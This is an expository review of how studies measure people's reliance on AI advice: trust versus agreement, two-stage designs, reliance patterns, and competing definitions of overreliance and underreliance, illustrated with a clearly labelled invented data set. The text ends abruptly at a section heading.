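# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI by whether the AI was correct

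## What is recorded when a person decides with AI advice

People increasingly make decisions with advice from an AI system. A radiologist reads an X-ray on which a program has marked a possible tumour, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default, and a student checks homework with a chatbot. Each of them can take the advice or leave it. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study what people do with such advice. Because AI systems make mistakes, much of this research measures how often people follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Researchers call it *appropriate reliance* when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

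Studies of AI advice borrowed their setup from older work on human advisors, replacing the advisor with a machine. In the original setup, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, one person (the judge) has to make a decision, another (the advisor) offers an opinion, and the experimenter observes what the judge does with it. For a long time, researchers studying AI advice mostly tried to get people to accept more of it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that this aim suits narrow tasks on which the machine is almost never wrong, and that AI now does harder work. They give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer without help but misses it because the AI gave a wrong reading.

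### Ground truth

To score both a person's decisions and the AI's advice, a researcher needs a *ground truth*, the answer treated as correct. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The reviews came from a collection of 800, half of which crowd workers had been asked to make up, so the researchers already knew which were fake. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, added visual noise to photographs with known labels and had people sort them into 16 categories.

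The results depend on what a study treats as correct. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) illustrate their theory with an imagined study in which people predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested. Court records can show whether that happened, but an arrest is not the same as a crime, so a researcher interested in crime might score the same predictions differently. Wrong labels also distort the data, because a study can record a person who rightly overrules the AI as having rejected correct advice.

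*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers have developed their measures mostly on classification tasks, where each item has one fixed answer; the output of generative AI often has none, and may need other measures. If someone relies heavily on a chatbot's advice about whether to leave a job, a researcher can study that reliance but cannot classify it as following right or wrong advice.

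### Trust, agreement and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, roughly a person's belief that the AI will help in a situation where things could go wrong. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. After the last hotel review, Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." *Reliance* is behavior in which the AI's advice shapes the person's answer. *Agreement* means only that the person's answer matches the AI's.

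Researchers have not always distinguished people's attitudes towards AI from their behaviour when using it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments that both set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan measured the share of cases in which people followed a machine's prediction about whether a review was deceptive, and reported that certain explanations increased trust. Cheng and colleagues surveyed people about an algorithm for university admissions and found that explaining it left trust unchanged. Both results could easily be right, even though they appear to conflict, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour while Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

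How far apart can the attitude and the behaviour be? They are certainly related. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more also went along with its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. That is a moderate link: differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in how often people agreed with the AI. Reliance can also occur with hardly any trust behind it. Schemmer and colleagues mention the bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that the advice is still the best option on offer. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of hallucinations and bad mathematics and used AI anyway, one reason being: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". (Interviews record what students report about their habits, which is weaker evidence than watching them.)

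In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, one group of undergraduates had five short conversations with an assistant powered by the language model GPT-4.5. In the first four, the assistant argued for the wrong answer, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had originally answered, and 61% of the students switched to its side. In a survey at the end, the same group rated the assistant's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7. The contrast between the students' answers and their ratings is striking, but two details weaken it. The fifth question was the one on which the student had been least confident, so there was little conviction to give up. The students also rated the assistant after their last answer, so the ratings may reflect some hindsight.

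A person can also trust an adviser in general and still decide that a particular piece of advice is mistaken. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a questionnaire about trust whether people will follow the AI, or from a record of people following it whether they trust it.

Agreement and reliance are easy to confuse because they often look identical. Suppose someone drives to work by the same road every day, and one morning a navigation app recommends that road. The driver takes it, so the route agrees with the advice, but the driver didn't rely on the app because they would have gone the same way without it.

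An observer can see which road a navigation app recommended and which road the driver took, but can't directly see whether the driver took it *because of* the app. That depends on what the driver would have done without the app. Reliance is therefore a claim about cause and effect, while agreement is only a comparison of two answers. Schemmer and colleagues write that reliance is directly observable because it is a behaviour, which seems only half right. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) review the common measures and object that several reported as reliance only count matching answers. Guo and colleagues build the distinction into their definition of reliance, which is the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer given that the person's own answer was different. They leave reliance undefined when the two answers are the same.

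### One-stage and two-stage designs

What a researcher can say about reliance depends on what the experiment writes down, and there are two common ways of running one.

In a *one-stage design*, the person sees the problem and the AI's advice together and gives a single answer. An answer given after seeing the advice is called a *final answer*. In a *two-stage design*, the person first works on the problem alone and commits to a *first answer*, then sees the advice and gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. The hotel-review experiment used a two-stage design. For each of 16 reviews, participants read the review, marked it as fake or genuine and rated their confidence. They then saw a line such as "the AI predicts that the review is fake" and could revise both the answer and the confidence rating.

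These two designs have many names. Tejeda and colleagues call them concurrent and sequential. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on reading X-rays, calls them the one-step and two-step workflows. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls them AI-first and human-first decision-making, and *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) calls them "immediate assistance" and "delayed recommendation". Variants include showing the advice only to people who ask for it.

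Most experiments on appropriate reliance use a two-stage design, chiefly because recording a first answer shows whether the person changed their mind. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-stage design and 4 used a one-stage design, with some using both. That count probably overstates how common the two-stage design is in the wider literature, because the reviewers kept only experiments with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures cannot be calculated without a first answer. Two-stage designs may well be less common outside the laboratory. Tejeda and colleagues note that many real applications show the AI's recommendation straight away because this is simpler and saves time.

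### The eight patterns

With a two-stage design and a ground truth, a researcher can score the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer as correct (1) or incorrect (0). Written in that order, the scores form a three-digit code for each decision. A person who starts out wrong, receives correct advice and ends up right produces 011. Someone who starts out right, receives wrong advice and adopts it produces 100. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) call the eight possible codes reliance patterns in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. Tables in the same order appear in the review by Raees and Papangelis and in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, by Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024). A one-stage design yields only the last two digits.

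For yes-or-no questions, the code also shows whether the person and the AI initially agreed. If one was right and the other wrong, they gave different answers. This is an *initial disagreement*, and it covers the patterns 011, 010, 101 and 100. If both were right or both were wrong, they gave the same answer, since there is only one wrong answer. This is a *confirmation case*.

In a confirmation case, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all yes. Schemmer and colleagues see no objective way to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves, and they leave such cases out of their measure. The advice may still have turned a hesitant yes into a confident one, which Campagner and colleagues would count as influence, but the three digits do not record confidence.

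Two of the confirmation patterns look odd because the person drops an answer that the AI agreed with. The person switches from the wrong answer to the right one in 001, and from the right answer to the wrong one in 110. On a yes-or-no question, the new answer cannot have come from the AI, because the AI recommended the opposite. Perhaps the person took a second look, distrusted the AI enough to do the opposite of what it advised, or clicked the wrong button. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that such cases count as reliance.

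The code does not show which answer a person gave, so a missed tumour and a false alarm are both recorded as 0. It also hides some changes of answer when there are more than two options. In an image task with 16 categories, like that of Tejeda and colleagues, a person might call a picture of a cat a bear while the AI calls it a dog. If the person then switches to "dog", the pattern is 000, the same as if they had kept their first answer, even though they followed the AI from one wrong answer to another. Campagner and colleagues accordingly state their eight patterns for decisions with two possible outcomes.

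### An invented data set

The table gives invented data for 100 yes-or-no decisions in a two-stage design, to make the patterns easier to work with. The data are not evidence of how people behave.

| Pattern | Person's first answer and AI's advice | What the person does next | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right | Keeps the right answer | 44 |
| 110 | Both right | Leaves the right answer | 1 |
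| 011 | Person wrong, AI right | Moves to the AI's right answer | 15 |
| 010 | Person wrong, AI right | Keeps the wrong answer | 10 |
| 101 | Person right, AI wrong | Keeps the right answer | 9 |
| 100 | Person right, AI wrong | Moves to the AI's wrong answer | 6 |
| 000 | Both wrong | Keeps the wrong answer | 14 |
| 001 | Both wrong | Leaves the wrong answer | 1 |

Accuracy at each step is found by adding the rows in which that step was correct. The first answer is correct in the patterns that begin with 1, which total 44 + 1 + 9 + 6 = 60 decisions, or 60%. The AI is correct in the patterns with 1 in the middle, which total 44 + 1 + 15 + 10 = 70, or 70%. The final answer is correct in the patterns that end in 1, which total 44 + 15 + 9 + 1 = 69, or 69%. In this example, people with the advice are nine percentage points more accurate than they were alone, and one point less accurate than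 if they had copied the AI every time.

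## Agreement with correct and with incorrect advice

The easiest number to get from a study of AI advice is the *agreement rate*, the share of final answers that match the AI's advice. In the invented data, final answers matched the advice in 44 + 15 + 6 + 14 = 79 of the 100 decisions, so the agreement rate is 79%. A researcher can calculate it without first answers or a ground truth, and for that reason it can't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

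Suppose the AI is still right 70 times out of 100 and people still agree with it 79 times. They might agree with all 70 correct recommendations and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Because each question has only two possible answers, they also get the 21 questions right where they reject a wrong recommendation, and finish with 91 correct answers. With the same 79% agreement rate, they might instead accept all 30 wrong recommendations and 49 of the correct ones, and finish with 49 correct answers.

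The usual remedy is to calculate the agreement rate separately for correct and incorrect advice. In the invented data, people agreed with 59 of the 70 correct recommendations (84%) and 20 of the 30 incorrect ones (67%). *Discrimination* means following advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and here the gap is about 18 percentage points.

In its broadest form, the *overreliance rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that people end up agreeing with, here 20 of 30, or 67%. The *underreliance rate* is the share of correct recommendations that people end up not agreeing with, here 11 of 70, or 16%. Raees and Papangelis call this way of scoring the traditional view of appropriate reliance. On yes-or-no questions, both rates are ordinary error rates, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so a study that reports accuracy separately for correct and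 incorrect advice gives the same information.

### Experiments that made the split standard

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether a person and an AI together could be more accurate than either alone, and whether explanations would help. In earlier experiments the AI had usually been much better than the people it advised, which left them little to contribute, so Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the two were about equally good. More than 1,500 people took part. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time. Every group with AI help used a one-stage design. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as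 highlighted words that supported the recommended answer.

The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were 89% accurate with the confidence figure alone and 88% accurate when they also saw the reasons for the AI's answer. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the average. On the book reviews, however, people who saw the same kind of explanation did 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most of those mistakes were easy to spot, and that people, who learned after every review whether they had been right, came to rely on the AI less. The difficulty of the items can evidently change how often people agree with correct and incorrect advice.

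Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured overreliance as the percentage of agreement with the AI when the AI was wrong. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave correct suggestions on 18 of the 24 scored questions. On the other six, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

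Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the advice, or commit to a first answer. The researchers call these requirements, which were designed to make people think first, *cognitive forcing functions*. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who saw its advice straight away agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with the forcing functions.

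Average accuracy would have hidden this too. Across all the questions, the two groups found the right ingredient 56% and 57% of the time. If the forced group did better on the AI's errors but no better overall, it must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the published averages gives about 67% for the forced group in those cases and 72% for the other group. Buçinca and colleagues did not report an underreliance rate, so this possible drawback of the forcing interfaces is easy to miss.

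Their result also depends on what counts as agreeing. The 64% and 48% refer only to the ingredient that people removed. If agreement also requires choosing the AI's replacement, the rates fall to 30% and 26%, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Because there were about ten options, people could also be wrong without following the AI. About a quarter of each group's answers on which ingredient to remove were errors of this kind, which a yes-or-no task cannot produce.

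Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four types of explanation with none. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and in another, 561 people predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. Each participant made 32 predictions in a two-stage design. Wang and Yin recorded people's predictions before and after the advice, but sorted the outcomes into "appropriate trust", "overtrust" and "undertrust". Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) still use "overtrust" for accepting incorrect recommendations. The effects of the explanations varied greatly with how much people knew about the subject. In *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), Wang and Yin report that on unfamiliar tasks many explanations neither improved people's understanding of the AI nor helped them adjust their trust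 to it. On a more familiar task, an explanation of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction did better.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) cite four earlier papers, including those by Bansal and colleagues and by Wang and Yin, for the finding that explanations make people rely on an AI more even when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) studied people solving mazes and reported a different result, stated in their title, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. As Raees and Papangelis summarise the reasoning, people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what a correct answer is worth to them, so they overrely less on help with an email to their boss than on a label for the mood of a tweet. If that is right, the findings need not conflict,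 because an explanation could lower agreement with wrong advice when people have a reason to use it for checking, and raise agreement when they take the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

### Agreement with language models

The experiments up to this point used AI systems that gave one prediction per item. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, applied the same split to chatbot answers. They began with 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people finally agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people finally agreed with it in 9 of those. It gave no answer in the remaining case. The broad overreliance rate was 69% and the underreliance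 rate was 3%, but Kim and colleagues give these numbers only as context because there were so few cases. People who agreed with a wrong answer were about as confident as people who agreed with a right one.

In this small study, ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer during a conversation, so its advice could be right at the start and wrong at the end. Kim and colleagues therefore had to choose which answer to score, and they scored the first. This problem does not arise when an AI gives a single prediction.

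Their main experiment avoided the difficulty by showing each person one fixed response per question. In it, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on the other four, and its responses came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The table gives the agreement rates. The overall rate in the last column is the average of the other two because each person saw one right and one wrong response of every kind.

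| What the response contained | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% |

An explanation on its own raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so people went from agreeing more with wrong answers to agreeing more with right ones. The last column doesn't show this change, because overall agreement only moved from 72.7% to 70.8%.

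In the top row, people who saw only a bare answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions. They had tested 32 questions on 50 people without AI help and kept the 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly, so the wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. The higher agreement with wrong answers therefore probably reflects the questions more than any general tendency to trust chatbots when they are wrong. The comparison between responses with and without sources is more reliable, because the study randomly assigned which kind of response each person saw for each question.

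In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model's output can also be partly correct, and they define overreliance to include delegating a decision that one should have kept. In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before they judged its draft. Asking them to identify the assumptions behind the plan reduced overreliance the most. Because a plan can have a single flawed step among several sound ones, a researcher measuring the rate of overreliance has to decide how serious the flaw must be before accepting the plan counts as a mistake.

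### One name for several rates

Some researchers count all agreement with wrong advice as overreliance, while others count only *switches*, cases in which a person first gave a different answer and then changed it to the AI's wrong one. The invented data contain 20 agreements with wrong advice, and 6 of them are switches.

After counting the switches, a researcher must choose what to divide them by. People switched to wrong advice 6 times, which is 40% of the 15 times they initially disagreed with wrong advice, or 20% of all 30 wrong recommendations. Measuring underreliance involves the same choice. People kept a wrong first answer despite correct advice 10 times, and a researcher can divide this by the 25 initial disagreements with correct advice or by all 70 correct recommendations.

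| Mistakes counted | Divided by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreement with wrong advice; all disagreement with correct advice | All advice of that kind | 20 of 30 = 67% | 11 of 70 = 16% |
| Switches to wrong advice; failures to switch to correct advice | Initial disagreements with advice of that kind | 6 of 15 = 40% | 10 of 25 = 40% |
| Switches to wrong advice; failures to switch to correct advice | All advice of that kind | 6 of 30 = 20% | 10 of 70 = 14% |
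| Switches to wrong advice; failures to switch to correct advice | All initial disagreements | 6 of 40 = 15% | 10 of 40 = 25% |

The choice of denominator changes which problem looks bigger. With the broad rates, people seem to overrely about four times as much as they underrely. If the researcher divides by the initial disagreements with each kind of advice, the two problems look equally large. If the researcher divides by all 40 initial disagreements, underreliance looks bigger. Researchers could therefore draw three different conclusions about what people need to change from the same 100 decisions.

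Researchers do use these versions. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose patients from written descriptions, first alone and then with a simulated AI's suggestion. They consider only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, and define overreliance as the fraction of those cases with wrong advice in which the person switches to it. This corresponds to the 40% figure. The restriction to initial disagreements appears just before the definition, and a reader who misses it would take the definition to mean the 20% figure.

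The denominator also matters for their results. Doctors with low trust in the AI rejected its correct diagnoses 68% of the time when their own first diagnosis was wrong, compared with 40% otherwise. These percentages leave out most of the AI's correct suggestions, because doctors were right 74% of the time without help and those suggestions only confirmed what they already thought. Chance determined when the simulated AI made its errors, so it is reasonable to assume that about 26% of first diagnoses were wrong whatever the AI went on to suggest. On that assumption, doctors rejected roughly 18% of all correct suggestions when their trust was low and 10% otherwise. Low trust still goes with more rejection, but both rates are much lower when all correct suggestions are counted.

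Dividing by all initial disagreements, as in the last row of the table, is harder to defend. Raees and Papangelis give this formula in the appendix to their review, although their main text describes overreliance as following incorrect advice. Only 15 of the 40 initial disagreements in the invented data involved wrong advice, so someone who switched to the AI's answer every time would have an overreliance rate of only 38%. The rate would also change with the mix of right and wrong advice. Read literally, their formula for underreliance counts every wrong final answer given despite correct advice, including the one case in which the person had first agreed with the AI, even though the denominator excludes that case.

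Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, the next most common measure. Eight of those 13 also reported underreliance. The other five, including those by Buçinca and colleagues and by Vasconcelos and colleagues, reported overreliance without underreliance, and no experiment did the reverse. An overreliance rate on its own is easy to improve for the wrong reason, since a person who always contradicts the AI scores 0% on the broad version but is wrong on every yes-or-no question the AI gets right. Eight experiments reported agreement rates and eight reported how often people switched. The way the reviewers chose studies probably makes overall agreement look less common than it is in the wider field. Ten experiments used relative AI reliance, which is measured only on people who started out wrong and received correct advice,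 and nine used its counterpart for people who started out right and received wrong advice.

### Errors the person had already made

The main objection to the broad overreliance rate is that it counts mistakes people would have made without the AI's advice as overreliance. In the invented data, 14 of the 20 agreements with wrong advice came from people whose first answer was the same wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues raised this objection, and their measure excludes these confirmation cases.

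If everyone in the invented data ignored the AI and kept their first answer, they would still agree with 15 of the 30 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 50%. They would also agree with 45 of the 70 correct ones, or 64%. The 14-point gap between these rates is most of the 18-point gap that looked like discrimination earlier. Anyone who does better than guessing on yes-or-no questions will tend to agree with correct answers more than with wrong ones, whether or not they have seen the advice.

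Researchers who use the broad rate often mean something narrower. Ghosh and colleagues quote Buçinca and colleagues on people who follow wrong suggestions when "the person would have made a better choice on their own". This description fits the 6 switches but not the 14 shared errors, which the broad rate also counts.

Errors that the person would have made without the AI still matter to those affected by the decision. If a radiologist and a program both miss a tumour, it makes no difference to the patient that the radiologist would have missed it anyway. Hospitals, courts and banks often keep a person in the process to catch the machine's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues worry about medical diagnosis for this reason. If the law or morality requires a human decision, they find it disturbing when explanations merely soothe doctors into agreeing. For an institution that wants to know how many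 of the AI's errors get past its staff, the answer is 20 of 30. A rate that left out the 14 shared errors would make the human check look far better than it is.

The reply shows that the number is useful, but not that "overreliance" is a good name for it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program needs to know how many new mistakes the advice would cause, and the shared errors are mostly irrelevant to that. "Share of AI errors that got through" would describe the 67% more plainly.

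How much of the broad rate comes from coincidence varies by study. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants answered the same questions without any AI. On the items where the AI was wrong, they picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so at most 51% of their answers could have matched the AI's mistake. Participants who saw the advice straight away agreed with the mistake 64% of the time. The advice therefore seems to account for at least 13 percentage points of that agreement, and probably many more, since participants who erred without AI could have chosen any of the other ingredients. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with wrong answers about 77% of the time on average, but most people in the pilot had got each question wrong without help. A large part of that 77% may come from people who would have given the same wrong answer anyway, and they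 can't be identified because the experiment recorded only final answers.

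## Recording a first answer and counting switches

In the invented data, 79 of the 100 final answers match the AI's advice. In 58 of those cases, the person had already given the same answer before seeing the advice. In the other 21, the person first gave a different answer and then switched to the AI's. Final answers alone would not distinguish these two groups, so Ibrahim and colleagues call agreement an approximation of reliance.

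The first answer in a two-stage design does separate them. It stands in for the answer the person would have settled on without advice, which nobody can observe. It is imperfect because people sometimes change their minds just from looking at a problem again. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who abandons a first answer that the AI disagreed with ends up with the AI's answer, whatever the reason. In the invented data, people changed their answer in 2 of the 60 confirmation cases, where the AI had agreed with them, or about 3%. If they had second thoughts equally often in the 40 initial disagreements, about one of the 21 switches would have nothing to do with the AI. The number could be higher, since learning that the AI agrees probably discourages second thoughts. Having to commit to an answer may also change how people treat the advice that follows.

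### From human advisors to AI

Psychologists developed this procedure to study advice between people. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that they saw a gap between research on group decisions, which mostly looked at groups of equals, and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Neither dealt much with cases like a patient consulting a doctor, where one person offers an opinion and another is responsible for the decision. The new setup removed most of the social interaction. The judge usually formed an opinion before receiving advice, so researchers could see what the advice changed.

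The procedure became common. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020, 82% of which used laboratory experiments. The typical experiment had this two-stage form. Participants usually could not choose whether to receive advice and did not meet the advisor. Treffenstädt notes that many experiments used computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier studies as the advice, so using an AI system as the advisor probably required little redesign.

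Medical researchers also made before-and-after comparisons. Friedman and colleagues (1999) compared what doctors concluded before and after consulting computer programs that support their decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that studies of people advised by machine learning models became common around 2020. They list Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) and Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) among those that measured how often people changed their first answer to the AI's.

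Counting these changes departed from the usual practice in psychology. Treffenstädt writes that when a task asked for a choice, judge-advisor researchers usually reported the share of final decisions that matched the advice. This is the agreement rate, even though they normally had a first answer on record. Many preferred to ask for numerical estimates, which let them measure how far a person moved towards the advice (the *weight of advice*). On a yes-or-no question a person can't move partway, so researchers can only count switches.

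The design also requires the person to have an answer before the AI contributes anything. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this may not happen in a long conversation with a language model, because the model can influence how the user frames the problem well before it recommends anything.

### The switch rate and accuracy with initial disagreement

The *switch rate*, often called the switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which people changed their answer to the AI's. In the invented data, people switched in 21 of the 40 initial disagreements, so the switch rate is 52.5%.

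The switch rate leaves out confirmation cases, where a person's first answer already matches the AI's. Someone who agreed with the AI on 79 of 100 questions from the start and never changed an answer would have a switch rate of zero, but the same 79% agreement rate as the people in the invented data.

*Accuracy with initial disagreement* is the share of initial disagreements in which the final answer is correct. In the invented data, people switched to the right answer 15 times and kept a right answer 9 times, so the measure is 24 of 40, or 60%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports both measures, but its printed formula for this one divides all correct final decisions by the number of initial disagreements, which would give 69 of 40, or 173%. The numerator has to include only correct final decisions that followed an initial disagreement.

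Is 60% good? The AI was right in 25 of the 40 initial disagreements and the person in the other 15, so people who always switched would score 62.5%, and people who never switched would score 37.5%. The people in the invented data did much better than if they had ignored the AI, and slightly worse than if they had given in every time. They went from 15 correct answers to 24, and those nine extra answers account for the whole rise in accuracy from 60% to 69% across the 100 decisions. (The two changes of answer in confirmation cases cancel out.)

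With more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so the same 60% could be a better result on a four-option test than on a yes-or-no test.

### Good and bad changes of mind

The switch rate counts a switch the same way whether the person corrects a mistake or is talked into one. Switches are easy to separate by whether the AI was right if the correct answers are known. In the invented data, people switched in 15 of the 25 initial disagreements where the AI was right (60%) and in 6 of the 15 where it was wrong (40%).

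This 20-point gap is better evidence of discrimination than the 18-point gap in agreement rates, most of which would have appeared even if everyone had ignored the AI. People who ignore the AI never switch, whether it is correct or wrong, so they show no gap in switching. We cannot tell from the split why people switched more often when the AI was correct. They may have judged the advice well, or they may have felt less sure of themselves when their first answer was wrong.

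The same switch rate can describe very different behaviour, depending on whether people switch when the AI is correct or when it is wrong. In the table, the 40 initial disagreements and the 21 switches stay the same, and only the division of switches between these two cases changes.

| Where the 21 switches occur | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
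| As many as possible to right advice | 21 of 25 | 0 of 15 | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| As in the invented data | 15 of 25 | 6 of 15 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| As many as possible to wrong advice | 6 of 25 | 15 of 15 | 6 of 40 (15%) |

A designer who learns only that a new interface raised the switch rate therefore can't tell whether to keep the interface.

Accuracy with initial disagreement distinguishes these three rows, but it can be the same for people who make different kinds of mistakes. People who switched to right advice 9 times and never to wrong advice would also finish with 24 correct answers out of 40. All their mistakes would come from keeping their own answer when the advice was right, whereas the people in the invented data also made mistakes by switching to wrong advice.

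On yes-or-no questions, a reader can use the two measures together to work out how many switches were to right advice and how many to wrong advice, provided the paper also reports how often the AI was right in the initial disagreements. Each switch to right advice adds a correct answer, and each switch to wrong advice removes one. There were 21 switches and the number of correct answers rose by 9, so 15 switches were to right advice and 6 were to wrong advice.

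### People who overestimate how well they did

He and colleagues wanted to know whether people who overestimate their own performance make poor use of AI advice. They were thinking of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate how well they do it. They expected these people to stick to their own answers when they should take the advice.

The study recruited 314 people online and analysed the answers of the 249 who passed every attention check. Participants answered four-option logic questions in a two-stage design. They completed two batches of six questions, with four more questions in between, and the AI was right on four of the six in each batch. After each batch, they estimated how many of the six they had answered correctly with the AI's help. Across both batches, participants switched in 45% of the cases where they initially disagreed with the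 AI. They got 57% of the questions right, compared with the 67% they would have got by copying the AI every time.

The next table shows the averages for the first batch, grouped by how people's estimates compared with their actual scores. In that batch, 101 of the 249 people overestimated their scores.

| | Underestimated | Estimated correctly | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 70% | 69% | 59% |
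| Switch rate | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 65% | 53% | 28% |
| Accuracy on all six questions | 72% | 61% | 45% |

The first two columns show the problem with the unsplit switch rate in real data. People who underestimated themselves switched about as often as people who estimated correctly, but the underestimators were right 12 percentage points more often after an initial disagreement. Much of the difference seems to come from cases where the AI was wrong, because the underestimators more often kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it.

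He and colleagues conclude from the last column that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance. The people in that column did switch less, but the cause is hard to establish because the researchers defined the groups partly by people's scores. If everyone had estimated their own score at four out of six, those who scored three or less would count as overestimators and those who scored five or six as underestimators, even with no difference in self-confidence. Turning down advice from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time tends to lower a person's score, which makes their estimate more likely to be too high. Rejecting advice could therefore have caused the overestimation.

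Another of their results also fits the overconfidence explanation poorly. If overestimators switched less because they were sure of themselves, they should have been especially good at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong. They kept them only 27% of the time, compared with 41% for people who estimated correctly and 67% for underestimators. The overestimators look more like people who did badly in every way than people who were too stubborn. However, the AI gave only two wrong recommendations per batch, so these percentages are based on very few decisions per person.

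Between the batches, about half of the participants received a tutorial that showed them the correct answers to the four questions and explained any mistakes they had made. Among the 37 recipients who had underestimated themselves, the switch rate barely changed, from 47% to 48%, but accuracy with initial disagreement fell from 68% to 44%. The switch rate alone would not have shown this effect. Among the 50 who had overestimated themselves, accuracy with initial disagreement rose from 27% to 41%, which narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance.

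He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators overconfident, or put them off the AI by showing them its mistakes. A simpler possibility is luck, because chance can strongly affect a score on six questions. People who scored higher than they expected in the first batch had probably been luckier than most, so they would tend to do worse in the second batch even without a tutorial, just as the overestimators would tend to do better. Comparing each group with similar people who had no tutorial would help to settle this, but the published analysis compares each group only with its own earlier results. Across all participants, the researchers found no significant difference in the second batch between those who had the tutorial and those who did not.

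### Advice from several AIs

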